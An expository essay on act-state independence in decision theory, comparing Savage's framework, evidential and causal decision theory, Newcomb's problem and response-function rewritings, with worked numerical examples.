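# Act-state independence: when an agent may treat its own choices as interventions

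## Acts, states and the assumption that they are independent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. The standard theory uses acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can choose. A state describes what the choice does not determine, such as tomorrow's weather or the contents of a closed box. An outcome is what results from an act in a state, and the agent assigns value only to outcomes. Because the agent seldom knows which state is actual, it has credences, or degrees of belief, which theorists write as probabilities P.

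Act-state independence is the requirement that the probabilities of the states be the same whichever act the agent considers. A bet on a coin toss meets this requirement so plainly that few people notice it. Other decision problems violate it, and for some, philosophers have argued for half a century about what it would take to meet it.

### Savage's scheme

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", which Heckerman and Shachter quote in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*. An act is a function that assigns to each state the outcome that would follow in that state. *On rereading Savage* (2021) suggests thinking of an act as a bet on the state of the world, with the outcome as the payoff.

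Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might draw up this table, with utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) in the cells:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −5 | 0 |

With a credence of 0.4 in rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of −1 and leaving it has 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0 = −2, so the umbrella comes along. In general, writing u(a, s) for the utility of the outcome of act a in state s, and summing over the states,

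EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

In Savage's formula, the probability P(s) of a state s does not depend on the act a. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that Savage attaches probabilities to the columns of the table, so each state must have the same probability in every row. This is harmless in the umbrella example, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

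Savage derived agents' probabilities from their preferences among acts. He proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with a single probability distribution over states and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The agent's bets reveal its credences. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows thinks rain is more likely. But this works only if holding the bet does not affect the weather. If a bet on rain made rain more likely, a preference for it would reflect the bet's effect as well as the agent's opinion.

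The assumption that states are independent of acts is built into the notation rather than stated in any of the seven postulates. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* makes it explicit as one of four conditions on a well-formed decision problem, requiring that the agent not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. Because this is a condition on her beliefs, she can satisfy it and still be wrong about whether she has that influence.

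### The windscreen

Suppose a driver parks in a rough street and a stranger offers to "protect" the car for 10 dollars. A new windscreen costs 400 dollars. (The case comes, in its essentials, from the philosopher James Joyce.) The driver's costs are as follows:

| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 410 | 10 |
| Do not pay | 400 | 0 |

Not paying costs 10 dollars less than paying in each column, which means that it dominates paying. It also has the lower expected cost whatever credence p the agent gives to a smashed windscreen, because paying costs 10 + 400p dollars on average and not paying costs 400p.

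This is bad advice because the offer is a threat. Suppose the probability of smashing is 0.05 if the driver pays and 0.9 if not. Then the expected cost is 10 + 0.05 × 400 = 30 dollars if the driver pays and 0.9 × 400 = 360 dollars if not. The dominance argument compared the two cells within each column, as though the driver would end up in the same column either way. Paying is worth the money because it makes smashing less likely, which a table with only one probability per column can't show.

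The same mistake is easy to make in less sinister cases. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she will have had more fun if she did not study, and that she should therefore not study. Schwarz gives her utilities of 1 for passing after study, −8 for failing after study, 5 for passing without it and −2 for failing without it. Not studying has the higher utility whether she passes or fails. But if she is 90 per cent confident of passing when she studies and only 20 per cent when she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. A party guest who plans to drive home could wrongly conclude by the same method that drinking is best, since the guest will have enjoyed the drinks whether or not there is an accident.

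### Two ways to let the act in

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey offered a remedy in *The Logic of Decision* (1965): let the probabilities of the states vary with the act. In place of P(s) put the conditional probability P(s|a), which probability theory defines as P(s and a)/P(a) whenever P(a) is above zero. It is the share of the a-cases, by the agent's own lights, in which s also holds. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest

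V(a) = Σ P(s|a) · u(a, s)

If P(s|a) equals P(s) for every act and state, EDT's formula reduces to Savage's, so the two agree in the umbrella problem. In the windscreen problem, EDT uses the conditional probabilities 0.05 and 0.9, so the driver pays. One drawback is that the definition of P(s|a) divides by P(a), so the agent needs a credence about what it will do, whereas Savage's theory assigns no probabilities to acts.

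Conditional probability, however, measures evidence rather than influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, but the first toss does nothing to cause it. If an act can be related to a state in the same way, V(a) will be higher because of good outcomes that the act indicates but does not cause.

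Causal decision theory (CDT) leaves such correlations out. Several versions exist. In a letter of 1972 to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional: that if the agent were to do a, then s would obtain. Lewis's own version of 1981 builds the causal information into the states. Each state k is a dependency hypothesis, a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts, and the agent maximises

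U(a) = Σ P(k) · u(a, k)

The probabilities are again unconditional. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that this stays close to Savage's theory because a dependency hypothesis already covers every causal link between act and outcome, so no act can influence which hypothesis is true.

CDT and EDT give the driver the same advice because the stranger responds to the payment itself. The theories differ only when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

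### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque one that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. The contents will not change now.

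| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let utility be money. For EDT the relevant numbers are P(full | one box) = 0.9 and P(full | both) = 0.1:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The evidential agent takes one box. For CDT, "full" and "empty" already serve as dependency hypotheses, since each fixes what either act would yield. With an even credence in the two,

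U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

U(both) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

and the causal agent takes both. The even credence is arbitrary, as the *Decision Theory FAQ* says of its own version of the sum. With any credence q that the box is full, the second box adds exactly 1,000. EDT is almost as indifferent to the details of the story. The predictor needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05 per cent of the time for one box to come out ahead, so a mildly perceptive acquaintance could play the part.

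A predictor can be right about 90 per cent of people even if far fewer than 90 per cent of one-boxers find the million, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for only 10 of 100 people, and nine of those 10 take one box. Of the other 90, nine also take one box. The predictor is right about 90 of the 100 people, but only nine of the 18 one-boxers find the million. The calculation for EDT needs the probability of the forecast given the choice, and the standard version of the problem simply stipulates it.

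The argument for taking one box is that people who do so average 900,000 dollars, while people who take both average 101,000, and money is the only aim in the problem. Against this, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would earn more. Whatever she has seen, she will signal "both". An agent who knows in advance what a fully informed and well-meaning adviser would say seems to have no reason to do otherwise. One-boxers do end up richer, but people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and buying the more expensive ticket would not make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they got and would have had 1,000 dollars more if they had taken both.

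Schmidtz and Wright attribute the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to what the agent believes about independence. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents, but only one if they could not rule out an influence. They observe that making the opaque box transparent changes only the agent's confidence that the state does not depend on the act, yet this is enough to turn a one-boxer into a two-boxer. This seems to explain many people's hesitation, but not the choice of a committed evidentialist, who grants that there is no influence and takes one box anyway.

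Savage's formula cannot settle the question, because its answer depends on how we draw the columns. If we relabel them "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the agent does. The same probabilities now apply to both acts, as Savage required, and the result favours one box by 900,000 to 101,000. The new columns are independent of the act only evidentially, and the original columns only causally.

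### Conditioning and intervening

Causal models give a compact way to put the difference. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. To get the probability of a complete course of events, one multiplies together the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter, in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), use a graph with just three nodes: a hidden state s, an act a, and a percept e, which is what the agent goes on to observe. Arrows run from s to a, from s to e, and from a to e, so that

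P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a|s) · P(e|s, a)

Newcomb's problem fits this graph. Let s be the agent's disposition at the time of the forecast, towards taking one box or both, with probability 0.5 each. The predictor reads the disposition and puts money in the opaque box only if the agent is disposed to take one box. The agent later acts on the disposition with probability 0.9. Let e be the money the agent finds.

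Conditioning on an act means keeping only the cases in which the act occurs and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Taking one box then counts as news about the disposition:

P(one-box disposition | one box) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

An intervention, written do(a), sets the act from outside the model. It deletes the arrows that run into the act, here the one from s, and leaves everything else as it was. The act then carries no news about its usual causes, and P(s | do(a)) is just P(s), or 0.5. For what the agent can expect to see, the two operations give

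P(e | a) = Σ P(s|a) · P(e|s, a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(e|s, a)

With the payoffs included, conditioning gives EDT's value of 900,000 for one box, while intervening gives CDT's 500,000. The whole difference comes from s, a confounder, which is a common cause of the act and of something the agent cares about. In the windscreen case, the arrow runs from the payment to the smashing, so do(a) leaves it in place, because do(a) cuts only arrows that run into the act. If nothing else links the two, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.9 whether we condition or intervene.

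The graph does not settle whether a choice is an intervention, and some theories settle it by definition. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) treats choosing as intervening on a variable of the true causal model. From this assumption it proves a counterpart of Savage's theorem in which the agent has credences over possible causal models. The assumption is natural enough for an experimenter turning a dial, since nothing in the apparatus influences the experimenter's choice. It is less obvious for the agent in Newcomb's problem, whose disposition is part of the model and does influence the choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* similarly notes that Savage's scheme does not directly apply when a hidden state influences the act, because the model specifies no separate distribution of percepts for each act.

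A system that predicts its own outputs must choose, each time it acts, whether to treat the act as evidence or as an intervention. Suppose a program has learned to predict sequences of actions and observations, and uses those predictions to choose its actions. Its model contains a term P(a|s), which it may have learned by observing agents who knew more about s than it does. When the program itself produces a, it can condition on a and infer something about s from its own output, or it can apply do(a) and leave its probabilities for s unchanged. This choice doesn't arise in Savage's framework, because acts there have no probabilities and no causes. Here the act is a variable in the model, so we need to determine which operation the system may apply to it.

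## Three kinds of independence and how they come apart

In Newcomb's problem, the states "full" and "empty" are independent of the agent's choice in one sense and dependent on it in another, so the requirement that states be independent of acts is ambiguous. Decision theorists have meant three different things by it, and a decision problem can satisfy any one of the three without satisfying the other two.

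### The definitions

Formal independence is a property of the framework. Savage's theory has it because the theory assigns probabilities only to sets of states, and an act is not a set of states. Since there is no P(a), there can be no P(s|a) that differs from P(s).

Evidential independence is a property of the agent's credences. It holds when, for every state s and every act a to which the agent gives some probability,

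P(s|a) = P(s)

Requiring P(s|a) = P(s) for every act a is equivalent to requiring P(s|a) = P(s|b) for any two acts a and b. P(s) is the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the agent's credences in the acts, so if those probabilities are all equal, each equals P(s).

Causal independence is a property of the world that holds when none of the available acts influences which state obtains. An agent who is sure of this will have P(s|do(a)) = P(s) for every act. But the equality can also hold without causal independence. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it, and the agent may turn it over. Turning it certainly changes which side faces up, but the probability of heads is 0.5 either way.

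These definitions all require more than logical independence, which *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, lists as a separate notion. Two propositions are logically independent if each can be true or false whether or not the other is true. Studying and passing an exam are logically independent, since some students pass without studying and some study and fail, but studying still makes passing more likely.

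### Why none implies another

Formal independence guarantees neither of the others, because anyone can write a bad table in Savage's notation. The windscreen table is one example. Nozick gave a more extreme one in 1969, presented here with added numbers. An agent must do A or B. Doing A pays 100 if she does B and nothing if she does A. Doing B pays 50 if she does A and nothing if she does B. She will therefore get nothing whichever she does. But if she takes "I do B" and "I do A" as her states and decides by tossing a coin, each state has probability 0.5, and Savage's formula gives A a value of 50 and B a value of 25.

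Causal and evidential independence, even together, do not imply formal independence either. In Jeffrey's theory, acts are propositions and have probabilities like any other proposition. An agent who has already looked at the sky may well think that carrying an umbrella neither affects the weather nor provides further evidence about it. The states are then causally and evidentially independent of the act, but Jeffrey's framework does not require them to be.

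Newcomb's problem has causal independence without evidential independence, since the choice is evidence about a prediction it cannot affect. The Prisoner's Dilemma can have the same structure without a superhuman predictor. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, two suspects must each confess or stay silent. Each serves 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 8 years. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the partner does, so CDT recommends confessing. But a suspect who is 80 per cent confident that the partner will make the same choice expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years after confessing and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years after staying silent, so EDT recommends silence.

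Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, dismissed the evidential answer to such cases, writing that "only an ostrich" would count the good news as a reason to act. He added that a two-boxer should happily bet, after choosing, that the million is not in the box. On his view, a different choice would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not the contents of the box.

### A drug with a hidden benefit

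For evidential independence without causal independence, consider an illness that is severe in half of all patients and mild in the rest. Of the severe patients, 80 per cent take a certain drug, and of the mild patients 20 per cent. Severe patients recover with probability 0.5 if they take it and 0.1 if they don't. For mild patients the figures are 0.9 and 0.7. Among 200 patients, the expected numbers of recoveries are:

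| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 58 of 100 |
| Did not take it | 2 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 58 of 100 |

Takers and non-takers recover at the same rate, 0.58, so learning that a patient took the drug doesn't change the probability of recovery, even though the drug helps both kinds of patient.

Intervening on the act shows how much it helps overall. An intervention leaves half of the patients severe and half mild, so

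P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

P(recovery | do(none)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4

The overall rates hide the drug's benefit because the people who took it were sicker. Without it, only 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 of them would have recovered. The drug raises this by 0.36 to 0.58, the same rate as among the people who did not take it, who were less sick overall. Stalnaker foresaw this pattern in his letter. The dependence between an act and a state may have a causal part and a non-causal part. If the two cancel out, the act is not evidence about the state, even though the agent believes it affects the state. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation only requires sicker people to be more likely to take the drug.

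### The dominance principle

One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state. According to the dominance principle, the agent should prefer the dominating act. The principle is appealing because it seems to require no probabilities, but as the windscreen example showed, following it can lead to terrible choices when the states are badly chosen.

If a dominates b, then u(a, s) − u(b, s) is positive for every s. Under EDT, the difference in value between the two acts is

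V(a) − V(b) = Σ P(s|a) · u(a, s) − Σ P(s|b) · u(b, s)

Under evidential independence, both conditional probabilities equal P(s), and the right-hand side becomes Σ P(s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]. No term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so V(a) exceeds V(b) and the dominance argument holds.

Without evidential independence, EDT can prefer a dominated act. Suppose P(s|a) and P(s|b) differ for some state s. Because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, some state s* must be more probable given b than given a, by an amount d. Let b have utility 1 in s* and 0 elsewhere, and let a's utility be higher than b's by ε in every state, where 0 < ε < d. Then a dominates b, but V(b) exceeds V(a) by d − ε. So EDT is guaranteed to agree with dominance, whatever the utilities, exactly when evidential independence holds.

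The proof for CDT is the same with P(s|do(a)) in place of P(s|a), provided that act and state together determine everything the agent cares about. Causal independence is enough, because it makes P(s|do(a)) equal to P(s) for every act. But the proof needs only the weaker condition that P(s|do(a)) is the same for every act, which the covered coin satisfies without causal independence. Suppose heads pays 10, tails pays nothing, and turning the coin over earns a bonus of 1. Turning dominates leaving, by 11 to 10 if heads ends up on top and by 1 to 0 if tails does, and its expected payoff is higher, 6 against 5. But if heads is already on top, turning the coin yields 1 instead of 10. The act must have no influence on the state for the agent to conclude that the dominating act is better whatever the facts are.

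The drug makes the two requirements collide. Suppose a patient values recovery at 100 and the drug's side effects at −5. She cannot tell how ill she is, and she regards her own choice as being just as informative about severity as anyone else's. She might draw her table with recovery as the state:

| | Recovers | Does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 95 | −5 |
| Do not take it | 100 | 0 |

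Refusing the drug dominates taking it. Alternatively, she might use severity as the state and enter the expected utility for each kind of patient:

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 45 | 85 |
| Do not take it | 10 | 70 |

Taking the drug now dominates refusing it. An evidential agent may reason by dominance from the recovery table, because recovery is evidentially independent of the act, but not from the severity table, because P(severe | drug) is 0.8 and P(severe | none) is 0.2. For a causal agent it's the other way round, since the drug affects recovery but cannot affect how severe the illness was. The expected utilities agree with these verdicts:

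V(drug) = 0.58 × 100 − 5 = 53 and V(none) = 58

U(drug) = 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65 and U(none) = 40

Neither theory contradicts itself here. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey's V(a) is the same whichever set of columns we use to compute it, provided each column's utilities are right. Dominance can therefore never favour opposite acts in two evidentially independent tables, because both results would have to agree with V. In this case, most people would side with CDT and take the drug, since it helps however ill the patient is.

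### When EDT and CDT agree

The two theories always agree if the states are evidentially independent of the act and each state fixes what every act would cause. Let k range over a set of such states. The proof has three steps.

First, exactly one k is true, and k together with the act settles the outcome, so EDT's value is V(a) = Σ P(k|a) · u(a, k). Second, evidential independence lets us replace P(k|a) with P(k), which gives Σ P(k) · u(a, k). Third, k already contains everything about what a would cause, so to work out what would happen if it did a, an agent needs only the probability of each k. The sum in the second step is therefore CDT's value U(a), and V(a) = U(a) for every act.

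The result also covers chancy worlds, where k may fix only the objective chance of each outcome under each act. Then u(a, k) is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by those chances, and the agent's credence in an outcome, given a and k, must equal its chance. In the drug case, severity fixes only the chance of each outcome under each act.

Both conditions are needed. In the recovery table, the states are evidentially independent of the act but do not determine what each act would cause, because knowing that a patient will recover does not tell us whether she would have recovered without the drug. Severity does determine what each act would cause, at least in terms of chances, but it is not evidentially independent of the act. If the patient instead let a fair coin decide whether she took the drug, and knew that the coin had nothing to do with her illness, severity would meet both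 conditions. Both theories would then value taking the drug at 65 and refusing it at 40.

If the k's are evidentially independent of the act, EDT and CDT assign each act the same value. The two theories can also recommend the same act when the k's are not independent of it. For example, if Newcomb's predictor were right only 50.01 per cent of the time, the choice would still be weak evidence about what is in the opaque box, but EDT and CDT would both recommend taking both boxes.

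### From Nozick to Lewis

In his 1969 paper, Nozick first proposed that an agent may use dominance only when the states are evidentially independent of the acts, meaning that no state is more probable given one act than given another. He came to reject this condition because of cases in which an act is merely a symptom of a state. In one, a man must choose between life as an academic and life as an athlete. He would prefer to be an academic, but he believes that a gene for a fatal disease also inclines people towards academic life. Choosing academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, but choosing athletics would not protect him from the disease.

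Under the revised rule, if the acts have no influence on which state obtains, the agent should choose the dominant act, whatever the conditional probabilities. If the acts do influence the state, the conditional probabilities matter. Nozick therefore thought that Savage had allowed dominance reasoning in too many cases and that Jeffrey had relied on conditional probabilities in too many. But he admitted that he had used words such as "influence" and "affect" more or less interchangeably and without explaining them, and much of the later work on CDT was an attempt to explain them.

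In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed an explanation of causal independence using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if the agent did something. The notation a □→ s means "if the agent were to do a, s would obtain". According to Dorst (2013), *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, they define a state s as causally independent of the choice between a and b if a □→ s and b □→ s are both true or both false. They calculate the value of an act a by weighting the value of each outcome o by the probability of a □→ o, much as Stalnaker had suggested in his letter.

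Gibbard and Harper argue for taking both boxes. The money is already in place, so "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both, the million would be there" are either both true or both false. They therefore have the same probability, m. Gibbard and Harper assign desirabilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 to the four payoffs, which range from nothing to 1,001,000 dollars. Taking one box then has an expected utility of 100m, and taking both has an expected utility of 101m + 10(1 − m). Taking both is better by 10 − 9m, which is positive for every possible m.

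Dorst objects that the definition does not capture causal independence. If the predictor is reliable in nearby possible situations as well as in the actual one, it seems true that the predictor would have foreseen either choice, so the million would be there if the agent took one box and the box would be empty if the agent took both. Dorst then computes values of 100 for one box and 10 for both, so a theory meant to recommend two boxes recommends one. His other example is the state "a year ago, I was a year away from going to the zoo". Whether this was true depends counterfactually on whether the speaker goes to the zoo today, but going today cannot cause anything a year earlier.

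The objection succeeds only if we let the past vary with the supposed act. Causal decision theorists normally hold the past fixed when they ask what would happen, so whether the million is there does not vary with the choice. The zoo case needs a different remedy, because the supposed past state is partly about the present act. David Lewis supplies one by requiring states to describe events distinct from the act.

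Gibbard and Harper also need to assume that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. Gallow shows why in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, using a bet that costs 100 dollars and returns 1 dollar if a coin lands heads. Nobody will toss the coin unless the agent bets, and there may be no fact about how it would have landed. If there is none, "if I bet, I would lose 99 dollars" and "if I bet, I would lose 100 dollars" are both false. Both then have probability zero, so Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as not betting.

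Lewis rejected that assumption, and his 1981 theory requires only that there be a fact about the chances. In his version, a dependency hypothesis is a conjunction with one clause for each available act, and each clause states what the chances of the various states would be if the agent performed that act. An act and a state together must describe an outcome fully enough that adding a dependency hypothesis would not change its value. Lewis had some misgivings about whether every dependency hypothesis could take this form, but he accepted that they could.

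A year earlier, Brian Skyrms had published a version that does not rely on counterfactuals, because he thought ordinary ones were too ambiguous to serve as a foundation. Each of his hypotheses fully describes the factors that the agent cannot influence at the time of decision and that causally affect the outcomes of the acts. States are therefore causally independent of acts by definition. A hypothesis and an act together determine the chances of the outcomes. Skyrms could then explain counterfactuals in terms of chances, whereas Lewis explained dependency hypotheses in terms of counterfactuals.

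Armendt finds that the four versions of CDT, by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis, and Howard Sobel, are similar in spirit but differ in philosophically important ways. They differ less for practical purposes. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula reduces to Gibbard and Harper's when there is a fact about which outcome each act would produce and those outcomes determine everything the agent values.

Gallow also shows that Lewis and Skyrms agree even if one of them divides the possibilities more finely than the other, as long as the agent's credences match the chances. If a coarse hypothesis and an act together fix the chances of all outcomes, splitting the hypothesis into finer ones cannot change those chances. The act therefore has the same value under each finer hypothesis, and the weighted sum stays the same. In the drug case, Skyrms's hypothesis might be "the illness is severe", and Lewis's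 "if she took the drug, her chance of recovery would be 0.5, and if she did not, it would be 0.1". Either way, taking the drug is worth 65 and refusing it 40.

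## Can a problem always be rewritten so that states do not depend on acts?

Lewis and Skyrms chose their states so that no act could influence them. An act could still be evidence about a state, as taking one box is evidence about the prediction. A bolder proposal would remove this evidential dependence too. If the probabilities of the states vary with the act, we would replace those states with finer ones whose probabilities do not. If this always works, act-state independence is a convention for drawing decision tables, and no decision problem can violate it.

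The finer states are response functions, which are rules that specify what would result from each available act. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013) gives the example of an inverter, an electronic component that, when working, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. A broken inverter might always output 0, always output 1, or pass its input through unchanged. The condition the component is in is the rule that links its inputs to its outputs. Someone about to send it a signal may not know which rule holds, but choosing the signal doesn't change the rule.

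Schipper's *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (2016) argues that any decision by a single agent can be written so that each state is a response function, which assigns a result to every act. Gibbard and Harper credited this idea to Jeffrey. With c possible results and n acts, there are cⁿ response functions. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* lists the four for a smoker deciding whether to quit: cancer either way, cancer neither way, cancer only after continuing, and cancer only after quitting. Nobody can observe which one is true of a given smoker, because a smoker who quits never learns what continuing would have done.

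### Newcomb's box as four functions

The contents of the opaque box can depend on the agent's choice in four ways:

| Response function | Take one box | Take both boxes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always full | full | full | 0.09 |
| Always empty | empty | empty | 0.09 |
| Full only if the agent takes one box | full | empty | 0.81 |
| Full only if the agent takes both | empty | full | 0.01 |

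Let the agent use these probabilities whichever act it considers. Savage's formula then gives

EU(one box) = (0.09 + 0.81) × 1,000,000 = 900,000

EU(both) = (0.09 + 0.01) × 1,001,000 + (0.09 + 0.81) × 1,000 = 101,000

These are EDT's figures, and every state has the same probability in both columns of acts.

The recipe is general. Write P(y|a) for the probability of result y given act a, and give each response function f the product of the probabilities of its entries:

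P(f) = Π P(f(a)|a), multiplying over all acts a

For example, 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9. The probabilities of all the functions for which f(a) = y add up to P(y|a), because each contains the factor P(y|a) and the products of the remaining factors sum to 1. With finitely many acts and results, an evidential decision theorist can therefore always use Savage's formula.

The product is one of many assignments that reproduce EDT's figures. In the order of the table, the probabilities p, p, 0.9 − p and 0.1 − p do so for any p from 0 to 0.1. The story of the predictor gives no reason to prefer one of these assignments, and EDT's advice is the same for all of them, so the functions seem to be only a bookkeeping device.

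### The cost of independence

All of these assignments give "full only if the agent takes one box" a probability of at least 0.8. In general, if the functions are independent of the act, a total probability of at least P(y|a) − P(y|b) must go to functions on which a yields y and b does not. This is because the functions on which a yields y have total probability P(y|a), and those on which b also yields y can make up at most P(y|b) of that.

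Taken literally, the table describes an agent who is at least 80 per cent sure that the contents of the box depend on its choice. That would be reasonable if a hidden mechanism usually removed the money when it detected a hand reaching for both boxes. CDT would then also recommend taking one box, because the functions would describe what each act would cause and would be evidentially independent of the act. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor has fixed the contents before the agent chooses.

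Someone who thinks the contents are already fixed allows only the first two functions. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) connects this view with a common assumption in CDT, that a free decision is counterfactually independent of everything outside its future. On this view, "always full" is just the old state "full". Given the predictor's record, its probability is 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if the agent takes both, so it again depends on the act. Assigning it the same probability under both acts would make the box equally likely to be full after either choice, which contradicts the record. An agent who accepts the record can hold that the states are evidentially independent of the act, or that the contents would be the same whichever act it chose, but not both.

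An evidentialist may refuse to take the table literally. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* replies on the evidentialist's behalf that an act that is more likely under some hidden states than under others should inform the agent about the hidden state, whatever the causal connection. This may well be right about what the agent should believe, but on this reading the 0.81 is only the product of two conditional probabilities, and the table adds nothing to the figures used to build it.

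Most of the causal content of such a table comes from which entries are zero. Heckerman and Shachter consider a doctor who may recommend a treatment or advise against it. The patient may or may not take it and may or may not recover, so there are four possible results and 16 response functions. They give probability zero to the four functions on which the recommendation changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether the patient takes the treatment. This reflects the medical hypothesis that the advice works only through the treatment, which would be false if a doctor's encouraging words helped patients by themselves.

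### Independence as the absence of confounding

Suppose that f says what would result if someone set the act from outside. An agent that conditions on a has

P(y|a) = Σ P(f|a), summing over the functions with f(a) = y

An intervention leaves the probabilities of the functions as they were, so

P(y|do(a)) = Σ P(f), summing over the same functions

If P(f|a) = P(f) for every function f, the two sums are equal term by term, and conditioning on the act gives the same answer as intervening on it. In Newcomb's problem with fixed contents, the probability of a full box after taking one box is 0.9 by conditioning and 0.5 by intervening, because taking one box is evidence for "always full".

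Statisticians call this independence the absence of confounding. In Donald Rubin's framework, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and nobody observes both. The pair is a response function. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) lists Rubin's idea among those similar to its own "mapping variable", which is another name for a response function. If the treatment patients receive is independent of their potential outcomes, comparing treated and untreated patients measures the effect of the treatment.

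The drug with a hidden benefit fails this condition, because sicker patients are more likely to take it. The recipe for making states independent can still be applied to the drug, just as it can to Newcomb's box. Takers and non-takers both recover at a rate of 0.58, so the recipe gives "recovers only with the drug" a probability of 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24, and "recovers only without it" the same. The resulting table matches every observed rate, but it implies that the drug harms as many people as it helps. The drug actually raises the recovery rate from 0.4 to 0.7, as a randomised trial would show.

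The equality of P(y|a) and P(y|do(a)) requires slightly less than full independence between response function and act. Another drug might make no difference to the people who would choose to take it, half of whom recover either way. Of the people who would refuse it, half would recover only with it and half only without it. The two groups have entirely different response functions, yet in each group half would recover if everyone took the drug and half if no one did, so conditioning and intervening agree. Without such a coincidence, dependence between response function and act will usually make the two probabilities differ.

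Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, states the condition without response functions, since he considers a pair of potential outcomes for each person unnecessary. In his example, a person with a headache wants to learn from other people's headaches whether to take aspirin. Dawid distinguishes between the treatment each of these other people was selected for and the treatment they actually receive. The selection is "ignorable" if, once we know which treatment a person receives, knowing the selection doesn't further help us predict how long the headache will last. It would not be ignorable if evening headaches lasted longer and people with evening headaches were more likely to choose aspirin.

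Dawid proves that, under ignorability, the duration of a headache given the treatment has the same distribution whether people take the treatment selected for them or an experimenter imposes it. But the data cannot be used to test ignorability, because everyone in them received the treatment selected for them. The most convincing reason to assume it is knowing that a randomising device made the selection.

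Decision theorists often assume the same condition for the agent's own act without stating it. Heckerman and Shachter call a variable unresponsive to a decision if, in each possible state, it has the same value whatever the agent decides. They prove, as their first theorem, that such a variable is probabilistically independent of the decision. In the proof, they take for granted that observing the decision gives no information about the state. Without that assumption, Newcomb's problem would be a counterexample, since the contents of the box are unresponsive to the choice but correlated with it.

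### What choices reveal

Savage derived a single probability distribution from the preferences of an agent that satisfies his axioms. Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that the same preferences also fit probabilities that vary with the act, as long as the utilities vary to compensate. Satisfying the axioms therefore does not show that an agent regards the states as independent of its acts.

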